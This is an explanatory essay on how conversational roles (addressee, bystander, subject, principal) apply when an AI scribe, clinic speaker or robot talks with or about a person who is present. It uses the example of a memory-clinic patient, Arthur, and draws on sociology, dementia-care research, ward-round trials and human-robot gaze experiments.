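# Whom an AI addresses when the person being discussed is present

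## Who are the parties when an AI joins a conversation?

AI systems now take part in conversations among several people. An ambient scribe, software that records a clinical visit and drafts the medical note from it, listens to a doctor, a patient and often a relative. Meeting assistants transcribe what colleagues say and summarise it afterwards. A care device in a family home may remind an older woman to take her pills while her son stands next to her. In such settings, the conversation often turns to somebody in the room (the subject), such as the patient or the colleague whose project is late. The AI may speak to the subject, or speak or write to somebody else about them.

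Most of these systems derive from ones in which one person types and a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, replies. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built for one person but came to involve more. It traces the "single-user assumption" to the format in which software passes a conversation to the model. Standard templates usually have one role, "user", for everything a human contributes, so a daughter's remark and her father's reply can both arrive under that label. The studies yielded 118 cases of risk, but only seven came from healthcare or care and six from households. These figures reflect what researchers have studied and may be a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

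### Kinds of hearer

Much of the vocabulary for conversations among several people goes back to "Footing", an essay in sociologist Erving Goffman's *Forms of Talk* (1981). Goffman objected that students of language pictured talk as two people taking turns, and that the word "hearer" was too crude to describe anything else. He separated listening from official standing in the encounter. A person with that standing is a ratified participant, even while daydreaming, whereas a stranger at the next table may catch every word without being one. Outsiders whom the participants can see nearby are bystanders, who overhear if they pick up the talk by accident and eavesdrop if they try to. Goffman thought that conversations normally have bystanders, and noted that good manners require bystanders to act as though they were not there.

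Ratified participants also differ in their roles. The speaker usually looks at one of them, the addressed recipient or addressee, and expects that person to speak next. The others are unaddressed. Goffman used the term "participation framework" for everyone's position relative to one utterance at one moment. The framework can change with the next sentence or when someone turns their head.

In *Using language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) gives an example in which Alan asks Barbara, "Did you see my dog run by here?" Connie is part of the conversation, and Damon is merely within earshot. Clark calls Connie a side participant and Damon an overhearer, who has no rights or responsibilities in the exchange. Alan has to make clear that Barbara is the one to answer and make sure that Connie understands the question. He can treat Damon as he pleases, and can even hide the topic from him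 by saying "you-know-what".

"Hearers and Speech Acts", a 1982 article by Clark and Thomas Carlson, explains what Alan owes Connie. They argued that a speaker in a group does two things with one sentence. When Alan asks Barbara a question, he also informs both Barbara and Connie that he is asking her. So an unaddressed participant learns what the speaker is asking, telling or promising somebody else.

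There is experimental evidence that speakers act on this difference in standing. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had "directors" describe unusual figures to a partner, who had to put them in order. The descriptions began long and shrank to short labels as the pair built up shared knowledge. Each director then repeated the task with a new partner. If the new partner had been a silent side participant earlier, directors kept using the short labels. If not, directors referred to the figures less efficiently, even when the new partner had heard the whole conversation and seen the figures. Describing odd shapes is different from discussing a diagnosis, but the experiment does distinguish being included in a conversation from merely overhearing it.

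Marta Dynel's *On the part of ratified participants* (2014) argues that a supposed bystander becomes a ratified third party once the speaker intends to communicate something to that person. For example, a nurse ratifies the visitor by the bed by loudly telling a colleague that visiting hours ended at eight, intending the visitor to hear.

Charles Goodwin's objection is more basic. He argues in *Interactive Footing* (2007) that Goffman provides a typology of participants when he should show how different kinds of people build an utterance together. An earlier essay written with Marjorie Goodwin, *Participation* (2004), attributes both the strengths and the limits of the model to the fact that Goffman analyzes the hearer in one section and the speaker in another. The criticism is fair, and it matters most for people whose speech or memory is failing. If a man starts a sentence, looks to his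 daughter for the name of a street and then finishes it himself, it is not obvious that the sentence had one speaker. Goffman's labels still work for the narrower job of saying whom a sentence was for.

Computing researchers have since turned these conversational roles into annotation rules. *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (2025) sorts the characters in a scene by whether the speaker explicitly speaks to them, whether the group recognises them as part of it, and whether they are attending to the utterance. A side participant must pass the last two tests, and anyone who fits none of the named roles automatically counts as a bystander. Read literally, these rules would make a patient a bystander if he stares out of the window while others discuss him. Goffman would still have counted him as a participant, because someone can be a ratified participant without listening.

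### Four roles that a private chat merges

None of these schemes has a place for the person under discussion, because they classify people by their role as hearers of an utterance, which is separate from being its subject. Goffman noted in passing that the two can overlap. A patient who shows a physician where it hurts is the object of attention and "also a fully qualified participant". Goffman also drew on a study of Scottish children's clinics, where the visit is about the child but the mother answers the doctor's questions. The doctor reads notes, instructs students and handles the child, but offers the child at most a few polite attentions. Even the mother may not know what the questions are leading up to, so being addressed does not guarantee knowing their purpose.

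When a woman alone with a chatbot types, "I keep losing my way home. Should I see a doctor?", she gives the instruction, receives the answer, is the person the answer concerns, and bears the consequences if it is bad. When other people join the conversation, different people can hold these four roles.

Suppose Arthur, who is 79, comes to a memory clinic with his daughter. Medical researchers call her his companion, meaning a relative, friend or carer who comes with a patient. A neurologist sees them, and an AI runs on the clinic's equipment. The clinic and the neurologist instruct the AI, which may speak or write to any of the three people in the room. Arthur is the subject for most of the hour, but his daughter becomes one too when the neurologist asks how she is coping. Arthur's wife is at home and does not drive, so if the visit ends with advice that he give up his car, she loses her lift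 to the shops. She is a non-user, someone who does not operate the system but whom it records, describes or affects. Arthur is also a non-user, unless somebody lets him operate the system.

The party giving the instructions is usually called the "principal", but the word has two senses. Goffman used it for the person whose position the words express, as distinct from whoever voices them or chose them. In Clark's example, a spokeswoman reads out a statement that an aide drafted, and the Secretary of State is the principal. Writers on AI use the word differently. For Chen and colleagues, a principal is a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources the assistant should represent or act on. From here on, "principal" means a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system is meant to act on, which widens the AI sense to include institutions. The two senses are easy to confuse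 because they often pick out the same person. The neurologist who tells the software to draft a letter also commits herself to its contents when she signs it. If she and the daughter want different things, identifying the hearers doesn't settle whose instructions should prevail, because that is a question of authority.

### Recording, speaking aloud and answering in private

Who fills these roles depends on how the AI takes part. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), following Clark, classes a minute-taker as an overhearer if they have no chance to interfere. An AI that only records Arthur's visit and writes the note afterwards fits that description. It is in the position of a bystander if the people in the room know about it, and of an eavesdropper if they don't.

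But this covers only the listening. The note is also an utterance. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, use "audience design" for the way people build what they say around the knowledge of particular listeners. The abbreviations and order of headings in a clinical note suit a clinician. Its addressees are the neurologist who checks it and the family doctor who acts on it. Arthur, whom the neurologist called "you" all morning, is "he" in the note, and if he later opens his record, he will find a text about himself meant for other people.

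Future readers can affect what is said during the visit. Clark describes dictating a letter for Ed to his secretary, Annie. When he says "I'll see you Saturday", "you" means Ed, not Annie. In the same way, a neurologist who says "gait unsteady" aloud so that the software records it is addressing a future reader rather than Arthur. Two of the basic features Clark lists for face-to-face talk are that it fades at once and that it leaves no record. A scribe removes both, so a remark can reach people who were not in earshot.

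An AI that speaks aloud has to choose an addressee, and it may be badly equipped to show whom it has chosen. Goffman observed that people often do this by gaze alone, with names as the audible alternative. A robot can turn its head, but a loudspeaker on a desk has only names and pronouns, and "you" could mean any of three people. The others also hear whatever it says. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, describe a study they ran with a colleague in which a robot summarized a patient's progress during a conversation between the patient and a healthcare provider. In one version the robot stressed compliance with the treatment plan, and in the other it stressed the patient's own choices and difficulties. Participants who read the second version thought the patient more competent, honest and self-disciplined. They were judging written vignettes,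 so the size of the effect in a real consultation is unknown. Still, the result suggests that a spoken summary can change the patient's reputation with everyone who hears it, not only the addressee.

The AI may also answer one person privately, on the neurologist's screen or the daughter's phone. Goffman called a side exchange among some of the ratified participants "byplay", and "collusion" if they try to hide it. The byplay he had in mind came with recognisable gestures, such as a lean or a lowered voice, but a text message has hardly any. Arthur sees his daughter glance down and cannot tell whether she is reading about him or about parking. The exchange is about him and he is sitting a metre away, but he has no position in it, not even as an overhearer. Some private answers are harmless or kind, as when the software warns the neurologist about a drug interaction and she then explains it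 to him herself.

| What the AI does | Principal | Addressee | Subject | Others affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a woman, alone, about her own memory | The woman | The woman | The woman | Perhaps nobody |
| Drafts the note of Arthur's visit | Clinic and neurologist | Neurologist, family doctor | Arthur, and his daughter where the note describes her | Arthur's wife |
| Asks Arthur aloud how he sleeps | Clinic and neurologist | Arthur | Arthur | His daughter, who hears the reply |
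| Answers the daughter's typed question about her father | The daughter | The daughter | Arthur | Arthur's wife, if the daughter acts on the answer |

### Three ways to ask about getting lost

Now let the clinic's AI put a standard question aloud, through a speaker on the desk, with all three people listening.

In "Has he been getting lost?", the pronoun rules Arthur out as the addressee. The neurologist has only just met him and wouldn't know, so the question must be for his daughter, and she has the turn. Arthur can break in, but nobody has offered him a turn, and his "No, I haven't" will sound like an objection to her evidence. On Clark and Carlson's account, the question still informs him that the clinic is asking his daughter about him. He learns that the clinic wants her account first, and he may suspect that it doubts his own. "Has Arthur been getting lost?" would also mention him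 without speaking to him. The annotation guidelines in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (2025) make this distinction for people labelling conversations, explaining that a name in a message does not automatically make its bearer the addressee.

"Have you been getting lost?" is direct address, which means speaking to the subject as "you". If the question comes from a loudspeaker, it probably needs Arthur's name in front. Arthur is now both addressee and subject, so he is the one to answer. His daughter is a side participant who knows what the AI has asked and can add to his reply. Arthur also learns that the clinic trusts him to describe his own life. Direct address has a drawback in a memory clinic, because a man who gets lost may not remember it. He may say no in good faith, and his daughter must then either contradict him to his face or keep quiet about the evening the police brought him home.

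"Has either of you noticed him getting lost?" is the oddest of the three questions, though it seems like a fair compromise. If the neurologist asked it, "either of you" could only mean Arthur and his daughter, yet "him" refers to Arthur as if he weren't being addressed. When the AI asks it, with three people in the room, the sentence makes better grammatical sense as a question to the daughter and the neurologist, which leaves Arthur out. He may answer if he decides that "either of you" includes him, but answering what he has "noticed" would require him to describe himself as an observer would. He cannot tell from the wording whether the clinic regards him as a participant. It would be better to ask "Arthur, have you had any trouble finding your way?" and then ask his daughter "Have you noticed anything?" Arthur would still hear her contradict him, but only after he had given his own answer.

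A scribe listening in might draft the same line, "Getting lost: yes, per daughter", for the record after any of these. A reader could not tell from it whether anyone had asked Arthur.

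## What happens to people who are talked about in their own presence?

When the neurologist asks Arthur's daughter whether "he" has been getting lost, Arthur loses a turn to speak, but it is less clear what else he loses. Sociologists and dementia care specialists, working mostly from observation, have thought the damage can be serious. The results of randomised trials on hospital ward rounds are much less alarming, but the trials tested something slightly different, and at least the largest excluded patients like Arthur.

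### The non-person

In *The Presentation of Self* (1956), Goffman used the term "non-person" for someone who is present but whom the others count as neither performer nor audience. His classic example is the servant who stands by while the host entertains, and whom host and guests treat as though he weren't there. Goffman also named the very young, the very old and the sick. Arthur, who is 79 and in a memory clinic, belongs to the last two groups. Goffman's list also includes recording stenographers, whose job the ambient scribe now does.

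Talk among several people always leaves somebody unaddressed, so going unaddressed for a sentence or two does not make anyone a non-person. Tone is a more useful test. Goffman wrote in his 1953 doctoral thesis, quoted in MDWiki's *Nonperson treatment*, that people may discuss the young and the very old "to their faces" in a tone they would normally use only if the person were absent. By that test, "He's been getting lost, haven't you, Dad?" is fairly harmless despite the "he", because the daughter is talking as if her father can hear her. "He's hopeless at night now, I don't know how long I can do this" is worse because it has the tone Goffman describes. The pronoun is therefore only a weak clue to non-person treatment.

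Goffman thought the role usually brought some subordination and disrespect, but he did not measure its effects. He also warned readers not to underestimate the role's value as a defence, since a patient can hide in it while other people discuss his bladder. Goffman also saw people impose the role on the powerful. On the island where he did his fieldwork, poor crofters sometimes coped with a visit from the privately educated doctor by acting, as best they could, as if he were not in the house.

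The disability-rights movement in Britain sums up the problem with the question "Does he take sugar?", which someone pouring tea asks the person pushing a wheelchair about the man sitting in it. BBC Radio 4 used the phrase as the title of a long-running programme for disabled listeners. The question is trivial, and nobody knows the answer better than the man himself, so the speaker can't justify asking his companion as the better source. The neurologist who asks Arthur's daughter about his getting lost has a stronger case, because she may know more about it than he does.

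### Kitwood's list

In *Dementia Reconsidered* (1997), the British psychologist Tom Kitwood describes 17 ways in which people undermine someone with dementia, which he collectively called "malignant social psychology". One of them is "ignoring", which Pavilion Publishing's *DCTL Module 2 Worksheet 8* (2021), a training handout that sets out the list, defines as carrying on "in the presence of a person as though they are not there". AAPACN's *Putting the person first*, written for staff in American nursing facilities, gives the example of staff who talk to other people while giving a resident care. Kitwood's category is wider than discussing a person in front of him, since the staff might be talking about their weekend. It also overlaps with others on the list, such as disempowerment, which means not letting people use the abilities they still have. A neurologist who asks the daughter something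 that Arthur could have answered is arguably doing both.

Kitwood did not think that carers were generally malicious. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia as a Means of Communication* reports his view that they often do these things without meaning to, but that the effect is still "highly damaging from the recipient's point of view". *Recognising and supporting self in dementia* (Kelly, 2010) describes the mechanism he had in mind, in which changes in the brain and bad treatment by other people reinforce each other until they cause severe psychological damage that nobody intended. Kitwood defined personhood as a standing that other people bestow, which implies that they can also withhold it.

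Kelly thinks this account leaves out how much people with dementia still express themselves, and she supplements it with the psychologist Steven Sabat's work. Sabat distinguishes three aspects of the self: the "I" with a single point of view on the world, the attributes people believe they have, and the roles they play in company. He argues that the first two largely survive even when memory and reasoning decline. Social roles are more fragile because they need other people's cooperation. Arthur can remember that he was a teacher, but he can't be the witty one in the family if nobody lets him finish a joke. If others talk about him in the third person for an hour, the only role left to him is that of the patient. This explanation of the harm seems more plausible than the idea that other people can take away his personhood. If it is right, the harm will depend on what else he gets to do during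 the visit.

Kelly's own study followed 14 people with dementia on three locked wards of a British hospital in 2005–6. Their scores on a 30-point test of memory and thinking ranged from 7 to 21. Over six months she did 17 six-hour sessions of Dementia Care Mapping, in which an observer codes how staff treat people and whether those people show well-being or distress. She also filmed weekly painting and collage sessions run by occupational therapists. On the wards, staff often interacted little with the patients and were sometimes abusive, and the patients fared badly. In the creative sessions, the therapists generally encouraged the patients, who did well.

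Several patients appear in both settings, so the contrast can't simply reflect sicker people on the wards. But the sessions also offered paint, company and a change from sitting in a corridor. Kelly did the coding alone, with regular advice from a trainer in the method. Her results support Kitwood's general claim that staff behaviour matters to people with dementia, but we can't tell from them how much of the distress came from being ignored, let alone from hearing oneself discussed.

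### What companions do in a medical visit

Arthur has brought a relative, so his appointment is a triadic consultation, a medical visit with three parties. *Investigating the Factors Behind Patients' Desire and Decision to be Accompanied* (Kılınçarslan, Dönmez and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers used to drop such visits from their samples as "contaminated". This excluded many ordinary visits, because a companion comes to about a third to a half of adult consultations. The share can be higher in serious illness. Fatigante, Zucchermaglio and Alby filmed 58 first visits to oncologists at two hospitals in Rome for *Being in Place* (2021), and companions attended 38 of them. Five of the six patients over 75 had brought someone.

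Earlier studies disagree about how companions affect how much patients talk. Fatigante and colleagues cite two, one of them on Italian women with breast cancer, in which a companion made no significant difference to how much the patient took part. Kılınçarslan and colleagues cite another in which companions often spoke for cancer patients about prognosis and treatment, although the patients were present and able to speak for themselves. They also describe research on visits before surgery, in which surgeons gave more medical information and patients revealed less about their lives and worries when a companion was there. Patients and surgeons were as satisfied with these visits as with others. People who bring a companion differ from people who come alone, so the companion may not have caused these differences. Even so, the findings are a reason for caution about satisfaction scores, which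 can stay the same when patients reveal less.

A child's visit to the doctor almost always includes a parent, who usually makes the appointment, knows the history and gives consent. A toddler can't describe an earache, so the exchange between doctor and mother in the Scottish clinics that Goffman drew on is partly unavoidable. There is less excuse for it as the child gets older. A ten-year-old knows better than her mother where it hurts, and a doctor who keeps asking the mother is making the same mistake as someone who asks a person's companion, "Does he take sugar?"

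Fatigante and colleagues transcribed the Rome visits turn by turn, including glances and gestures, and found that companions tended to stay at the edge of the conversation. In one visit the oncologist asked a man whether he had any other illnesses, and he said no. His wife kept quiet until the doctor began to write this down, then whispered a correction without looking at anybody. Her husband began to repeat the name of the illness, glaucoma. The doctor asked him, rather than her, for the details, so he was still the one giving his history even though she had changed the medical record.

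Another man, who could barely speak after surgery on his tongue, had named his wife as his spokeswoman. The doctor kept looking at him while asking questions, and so did his wife while answering them. When he shook his head and told her "no", she took a long look at him, then told the doctor that he did have "some" arrhythmia. Her answer still contradicted him, but he had been able to object before she gave it. Doctors also protected the patient's position. When one companion asked how long each infusion would last, the doctor addressed most of her reply to the patient and turned to the companion mainly to give the figure.

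In the exchanges they analysed, a companion referred to the patient in the third person only once. The patient had had cancer before and was afraid of a rise in her CA 125, a blood marker that can indicate a recurrence of ovarian cancer. The oncologist had told her to stop her "obsessive" checking. As he got up to examine her, her husband asked if he could say something, pointed at her, and explained that she was particularly sensitive and had built up her own theory over the years. His pointing kept her in the conversation, although what he said resembled non-person treatment and made her seem a little odd. She used the opening to bring up what her radiologist had said, so the oncologist had to deal with her worry again.

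Fatigante and colleagues picked their excerpts as clear illustrations, so the excerpts don't show how often this happens. Everyone in the room had agreed to be filmed, and the patients were 55 on average. Most of them could give their own history with a little prompting, but a whispered prompt won't help Arthur if he has no memory of the evening in question. The study does establish that a companion can supply facts, and even correct the patient, without taking the patient's place.

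### Why interpreters ask people to speak past them

Medical interpreters have made direct address a professional norm. A trained interpreter usually asks the doctor and the patient to look at and talk to each other. The doctor then says "Where does it hurt?" instead of "Ask her where it hurts". When the patient answers, the interpreter says "My chest hurts" in the doctor's language, not "She says her chest hurts". Interpreters who need to speak for themselves refer to themselves as "the interpreter", so that "I" always means the patient or the doctor.

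Some of the reasons for this have to do with accuracy. Reporting in the third person encourages interpreters to summarize, so "since the week my husband died" may become "She says she's had it for a while". A doctor who speaks to the patient also tends to watch her, and can see her wince. The interpreter may also start answering for the patient. If the doctor asks "Is she taking her tablets?", an interpreter who heard the answer at the last appointment may say yes without asking her.

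The other reason is respect, since the patient is the one who is ill and has to decide. But the arguments from accuracy hold even for a patient who doesn't mind being "she", so the norm has a stronger basis than hurt feelings alone would give it. It is harder to apply in some cases. Someone with dementia may well think the interpreter's own chest hurts, and a daughter who interprets for her father will probably say "he" whatever the guidance. Fatigante and colleagues left one visit out of their analysis because the patient spoke no Italian, and the companion who translated for her had changed the pattern of turns too much for comparison.

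### Presenting a patient at the bedside

Doctors in teaching hospitals routinely discuss patients in front of them. *Patients' Preference for Participation in Medical Decision-Making* describes Swiss ward rounds in which a senior consultant who doesn't know the patient joins the team, a junior doctor presents the case, and the team debates it. The patient hears all of this if it happens at the bedside and none of it if it happens in the corridor. Even at the bedside, the junior doctor addresses the presentation to the consultant. Researchers can randomly assign patients to bedside or corridor rounds, which is about as close as anyone has come to an experiment on hearing oneself discussed.

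*The effect of bedside case presentations on patients' perceptions* (1997) reports an early trial. Four teams of doctors presented their cases either at the bedside or in a conference room, switching each week for three weeks. Patients filled in a questionnaire within 24 hours of admission. The 95 who had bedside presentations thought their doctors had spent ten minutes with them on the morning round, compared with six minutes for the 87 whose cases were presented in a conference room. The bedside group also had slightly better opinions of other aspects of their care, but none of those other differences was statistically significant. Patients who had not finished high school were more likely to complain of confusing terms and poor explanations.

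The BEDSIDE-OUTSIDE trial was larger, with 919 adults at three Swiss hospitals between 2017 and 2019. In one group, the team presented and discussed the whole case in front of the patient. In the other, it talked mainly in the hallway and then came in with a short summary. Patients in the two groups rated their knowledge of their illness, treatment and further care almost identically, at 79.5 and 79.4 out of 100. Bedside rounds were about two minutes shorter. However, *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round* (Gross, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same trial, restates the findings that patients at the bedside were more confused and teams more often avoided sensitive topics.

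The confusion is unsurprising on Clark's account, because a junior doctor presenting to a consultant words sentences for the consultant. The doctor treats the patient as an overhearer, even though he is lying in the middle of the group. Doctors on a round also think aloud, listing possible diagnoses. This is routine for the team, but each item is news to the patient, and the list may include a diagnosis that nobody has told him about.

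It is harder to say whether avoiding sensitive topics is good or bad. A man who drinks may be grateful that the team didn't discuss it within earshot of his neighbour, but if nobody raises it later, he loses the chance to talk about it. Doctors in the trial preferred to discuss such topics outside, but their patients seem to have been less worried. Patients with a sensitive topic, such as a tumour or a psychiatric illness, rated doctors 91 out of 100 for respecting their privacy, about the same as other patients did.

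Other research on bedside rounds mostly finds that patients like them. *Contemporary practice of standardised bedside teaching rounds* reviews three studies of patient satisfaction. Patients significantly preferred bedside rounds in two, and the third found no difference. In *Bedside or not bedside*, a study on rehabilitation wards, patients who had bedside rounds found it easier to get information and voice their worries, and felt no less respected as individuals, but they were less willing to recommend the hospital. *Bedside teaching in medical education* reports that between 77 and 85 per cent of patients enjoy bedside teaching. It also describes a study that measured patients' heart rate, blood pressure and the stress hormone norepinephrine during teaching rounds and found no sign of increased stress.

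The trials compare a discussion the patient can hear with one he can't, and doctors talk about him in both, so the trials don't show whether people mind being talked about in the third person. Arthur might well prefer hearing the neurologist discuss him to knowing that she is doing it behind a door, and still prefer that she spoke to him. The two groups may have differed little in how often staff talked about the patient. Gross and colleagues rated recordings of the Swiss rounds and found that, after the case discussion, staff had talked about the patient instead of with the patient in 680 of the 919 cases (74 per cent), with both groups counted together.

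Yet these patients gave their doctors more than 95 out of 100 for treating them with respect, and rated their discomfort during the round below 10. Perhaps adults who understand what a ward round is for don't take it personally. They may also have answered politely because they were still in the hospital when a researcher asked. The team had not validated its questionnaire, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to show.

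Among patients with sensitive topics, roughly the less satisfied half rated their own participation in the discussion lower than the rest did (52 versus 68). Doctors had also contradicted or corrected them more often (16 per cent of cases versus 7). These are correlations, and unhappy patients may simply argue more. Gross and colleagues do not single out being talked about as a risk factor for low satisfaction.

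The Swiss trial excluded people with cognitive impairment or severe hearing loss. These are probably the patients staff are most tempted to talk over, and they are the ones Kitwood was writing about, so the best-designed study here did not test his claim about lasting psychological damage. The trial is reassuring about a lucid adult who hears himself discussed for ten minutes and can ask a question at the end, but a man who hears it every day in a care home is in a very different position.

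### When patients want someone to speak for them

Some patients are glad to let someone else talk for them. The man in Rome who had had tongue surgery asked his wife to do it. Someone who has just learned that she needs chemotherapy may take in very little of what follows. Fatigante and colleagues observed that companions asked more of the questions about side effects than patients did. They also cite research in which companions took notes, remembered things and explained the doctor's words afterwards. In visits with terminally ill patients, a companion's remark sometimes gave the patient an opening to ask how long she had to live. A rule that everybody must always address only the patient would get in the way of this help.

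There is some evidence that the patient's own wishes should decide whether a relative is involved. Kılınçarslan and colleagues cite a finding that patients who want to make decisions with their family tend to have better outcomes when a relative comes along. The finding applies only to patients who wanted company.

Kılınçarslan and colleagues surveyed 285 patients at a family medicine clinic in Turkey. Of the 140 who came with someone, 82 said they would rather have come alone, while only 17 of the 145 who came alone would have liked a companion. Needing help with transport was the only factor that predicted coming with a companion, and it multiplied the odds by about 26. A relative in the consulting room may be there only because she drove the patient, so her presence is poor evidence that the patient asked her to speak for him.

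These patients were 37 on average, and the survey left out anyone too ill to answer it. Older people were more likely to want a companion. In an earlier study, which Kılınçarslan and colleagues also cite, nobody said they never wanted one, and about a quarter of those who had come alone would have preferred company. The Turkish questionnaire asked only about coming to the clinic with someone, so some of the 82 may have been happy to leave their companion in the waiting room, and others may have wanted one beside them as long as they could answer for themselves.

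## Does being addressed matter when the speaker is a machine?

If a neurologist discusses Arthur with others in the room instead of speaking to him, he can resent it and she can apologise. When the clinic's software asks the room "Has he been getting lost?", it is less clear that anyone has slighted him. Philosophers have described in some detail what one person acknowledges in another by speaking to him, but they had human speakers in mind, and some of what they say does not apply to a machine.

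### What one person acknowledges by saying "you"

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes towards other people. In the participant attitude, we care whether others mean us well or ill, and we respond with gratitude, resentment or hurt feelings. In the objective attitude, we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Strawson thought this attitude suited people with serious mental illness and, up to a point, small children. He noted that we sometimes take it towards ordinary adults too, for example to escape the strains of involvement.

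A memory clinic needs the objective attitude, because the neurologist has to treat Arthur's lapses as symptoms. It becomes a problem when nobody in the room takes any other attitude to him, which can happen even when they address him as "you." Strawson thought that someone with a wholly objective attitude could still talk to a person, and even negotiate with him, but could not reason with him. A nurse who coaxes Arthur with "You're going to be good for me today, aren't you?" is managing him while speaking to him.

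The American philosopher Stephen Darwall ties respect more closely to address. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* describes "second-personal" reasons, which depend on one person's authority to make a claim on another. Suppose a stranger is standing on your foot. You could tell him that it hurts, which gives him the reason anybody has to want pain to stop. You could also demand that he get off because it is your foot, which makes him answerable to you, and he owes the demand at least some consideration. By making the demand, you treat him as someone who can recognise a legitimate claim and could make claims on you in turn.

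Questions work in a similar way. In the 3:AM interview *From the second person*, Darwall points out that by asking him a question, the interviewer assumed the standing to ask it and expected him to see it as some reason to answer. He adds that the readers are "overhearing" and may not share that standpoint. Arthur is in the readers' position when the neurologist questions his daughter. Because nobody has asked him anything, nobody has treated him as someone who could answer.

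In *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd (2014) examine how much a patient's word counts once he gives it. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of "testimonial injustice", in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. They argue that ill people are especially vulnerable to this because others presume them to be confused or emotionally unstable. Illness is also hard to describe in words that healthy people understand. One physician told them that patients say a lot of irrelevant things, such as that their elbow hurts when they eat lettuce, and that the task was to listen for the important parts and ignore the rest.

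Not asking a patient at all is an extreme version of this, and Fricker recognised that prejudice can silence people before they speak. But in a memory clinic, the presumption that a patient is unreliable may be correct. If tests show that Arthur forgets recent events, it is fair to give less weight to his account of last Tuesday, but it would be unjust to ignore him on whether he sleeps badly or dreads giving up the car.

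Cardiff University's *Testimonial injustice in healthcare*, a reply to Carel and Kidd, suggests that in some of their cases professionals may have failed to acknowledge what a patient told them, rather than committed testimonial injustice. That failure calls for better communication skills, whereas testimonial injustice calls for work on biased attitudes. The distinction is useful here because software can communicate badly whether or not it has attitudes.

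### An empty "you"

The strongest objection to applying any of this to machines is that a machine recognises no one. It bears Arthur no good or ill will and presupposes nothing about his authority, so its choice between "you" and "he" neither gives him respect nor withdraws it. Similarly, a parking machine that displays "Thank you, drive safely" isn't being considerate. In *Can health technologies be "care optimizers"?*, Onder and Ilkilic (2026) argue that digital systems profoundly change the relationship between doctor and patient, but even they accept that these systems lack moral agency and intentions.

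Darwall's account strengthens the objection. If the software has no authority of its own, its question gives Arthur no second-personal reason to answer, and he can't hold it accountable for asking. One could even argue that a friendly "you" is worse than none, because it makes him feel respected when he isn't.

Even if the objection is right that the machine has no attitudes to express, its wording still matters, because addressing someone also gives them a turn to speak. "Arthur, how do you sleep?" gives Arthur the floor in much the way that a waiting-room display showing "43" gives a turn to the person holding that ticket. The machine doesn't need to have attitudes for Arthur to get his chance to speak.

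Much of Carel and Kidd's worry still applies when the speaker is a machine. If the software puts every question to the daughter, the neurologist hears only the daughter's testimony, and Arthur's is ignored without anyone having judged it. Onder and Ilkilic argue that technology influences whom clinicians find credible and which evidence carries weight, and their argument doesn't require the technology to have beliefs.

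Other people may also copy the machine. If the clinic's system always refers to Arthur as "he", his daughter and the neurologist may start doing the same. This reply doesn't require the machine to have attitudes either, but it does depend on whether people copy machines in this way, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Another reply is that the clinic chose the system. A hospital that prints "To be completed by the carer" on all its memory questionnaires has taken a view of its patients, even though the form itself holds no view. The clinic does have the standing to question Arthur, and it can receive his complaint. On this account, the respect or disrespect comes from the people who deployed the machine, so the reply holds only if somebody made the choice or should have.

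Often nobody has chosen a language model's exact words. In *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?*, Müller, Jeschke and Richert (2025) give an example of how this goes wrong. A German-speaking robot may greet a family with "Wie kann ich dir helfen?", which offers help to only one person, because its designers followed conventions from English, where "you" can be singular or plural. The designers didn't mean to leave anyone out, so the greeting is careless rather than contemptuous, but that excuse is weaker once somebody has pointed out the problem.

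### What a robot's gaze can do

Experiments with robots test the reply about turns fairly directly. In *Footing In Human-Robot Conversations*, Mutlu, Shiwa and colleagues (2009) had a humanlike robot play a travel agent for 36 pairs of male Japanese students. It asked them to choose between Spain and Turkey, then told them about the trip, asking questions along the way. An experimenter triggered its lines from a fixed set, and only its gaze differed between pairs, while the wording stayed essentially the same.

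The researchers had first filmed human speakers to see how they divided their gaze. In one version, the robot treated both students as addressees. In another, it had one addressee and one bystander, whom it greeted and then looked at for only 8 per cent of the time, in short glances. In the third, it never acknowledged the second student, whom the researchers called an overhearer. Addressees got over 70 per cent of the robot's gaze, and it looked only at them at the end of a question to signal that it was their turn to speak.

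The students took 302 of the 311 turns the robot offered. Addressees spoke more often and for longer than the others, partly because the robot offered turns to nobody else. More strikingly, the others hardly ever tried to take a turn. Apart from greetings, they spoke only when the addressee passed them a question. These were healthy young men with nothing at stake, and the robot could not have been offended, yet a few minutes of its gaze was enough to keep one member of a pair quiet.

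Addressees also said they had paid more attention and felt more like part of a group. Neither bystanders nor overhearers had a turn, but bystanders felt less ignored and liked the robot more, so its brief glances seem to have had an effect. Despite the reported difference in attention, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they remembered. Out of eight questions about the trip, addressees got 3.2 right on average, bystanders 3.8 and overhearers 2.8. Mutlu and colleagues suspect that some students already knew the answers.

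In a more recent study, *Beyond Attention*, Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025) invited 35 international students in Germany, in groups of five, to a practice job interview with the humanoid robot Ameca. The robot's gaze-tracking software selected which student would get each of eight questions. Students who received a smaller share of the robot's questions and responses felt more ignored, and those who felt ignored also felt less recognised and were in a worse mood.

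An equal share would have been a fifth. The feeling of exclusion rose more steeply once a student's share fell below roughly a tenth, so people seem to tolerate some unevenness. That threshold comes from fitting a line to data from 35 people and may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to be left out, so nervousness, for example, may explain both why a student attracted less attention and why they felt worse.

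Where people stood best predicted who got left out. Gender, age, height and German proficiency made no significant difference by themselves. The person at the end of the row got fewer questions, even though nothing in the software disfavoured them. Arthur might lose his turn because of where somebody put his chair. Arlinghaus and colleagues propose a simple correction in which the robot tracks how much attention each person has had and turns next to whoever has had the least.

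### Being left out by a machine

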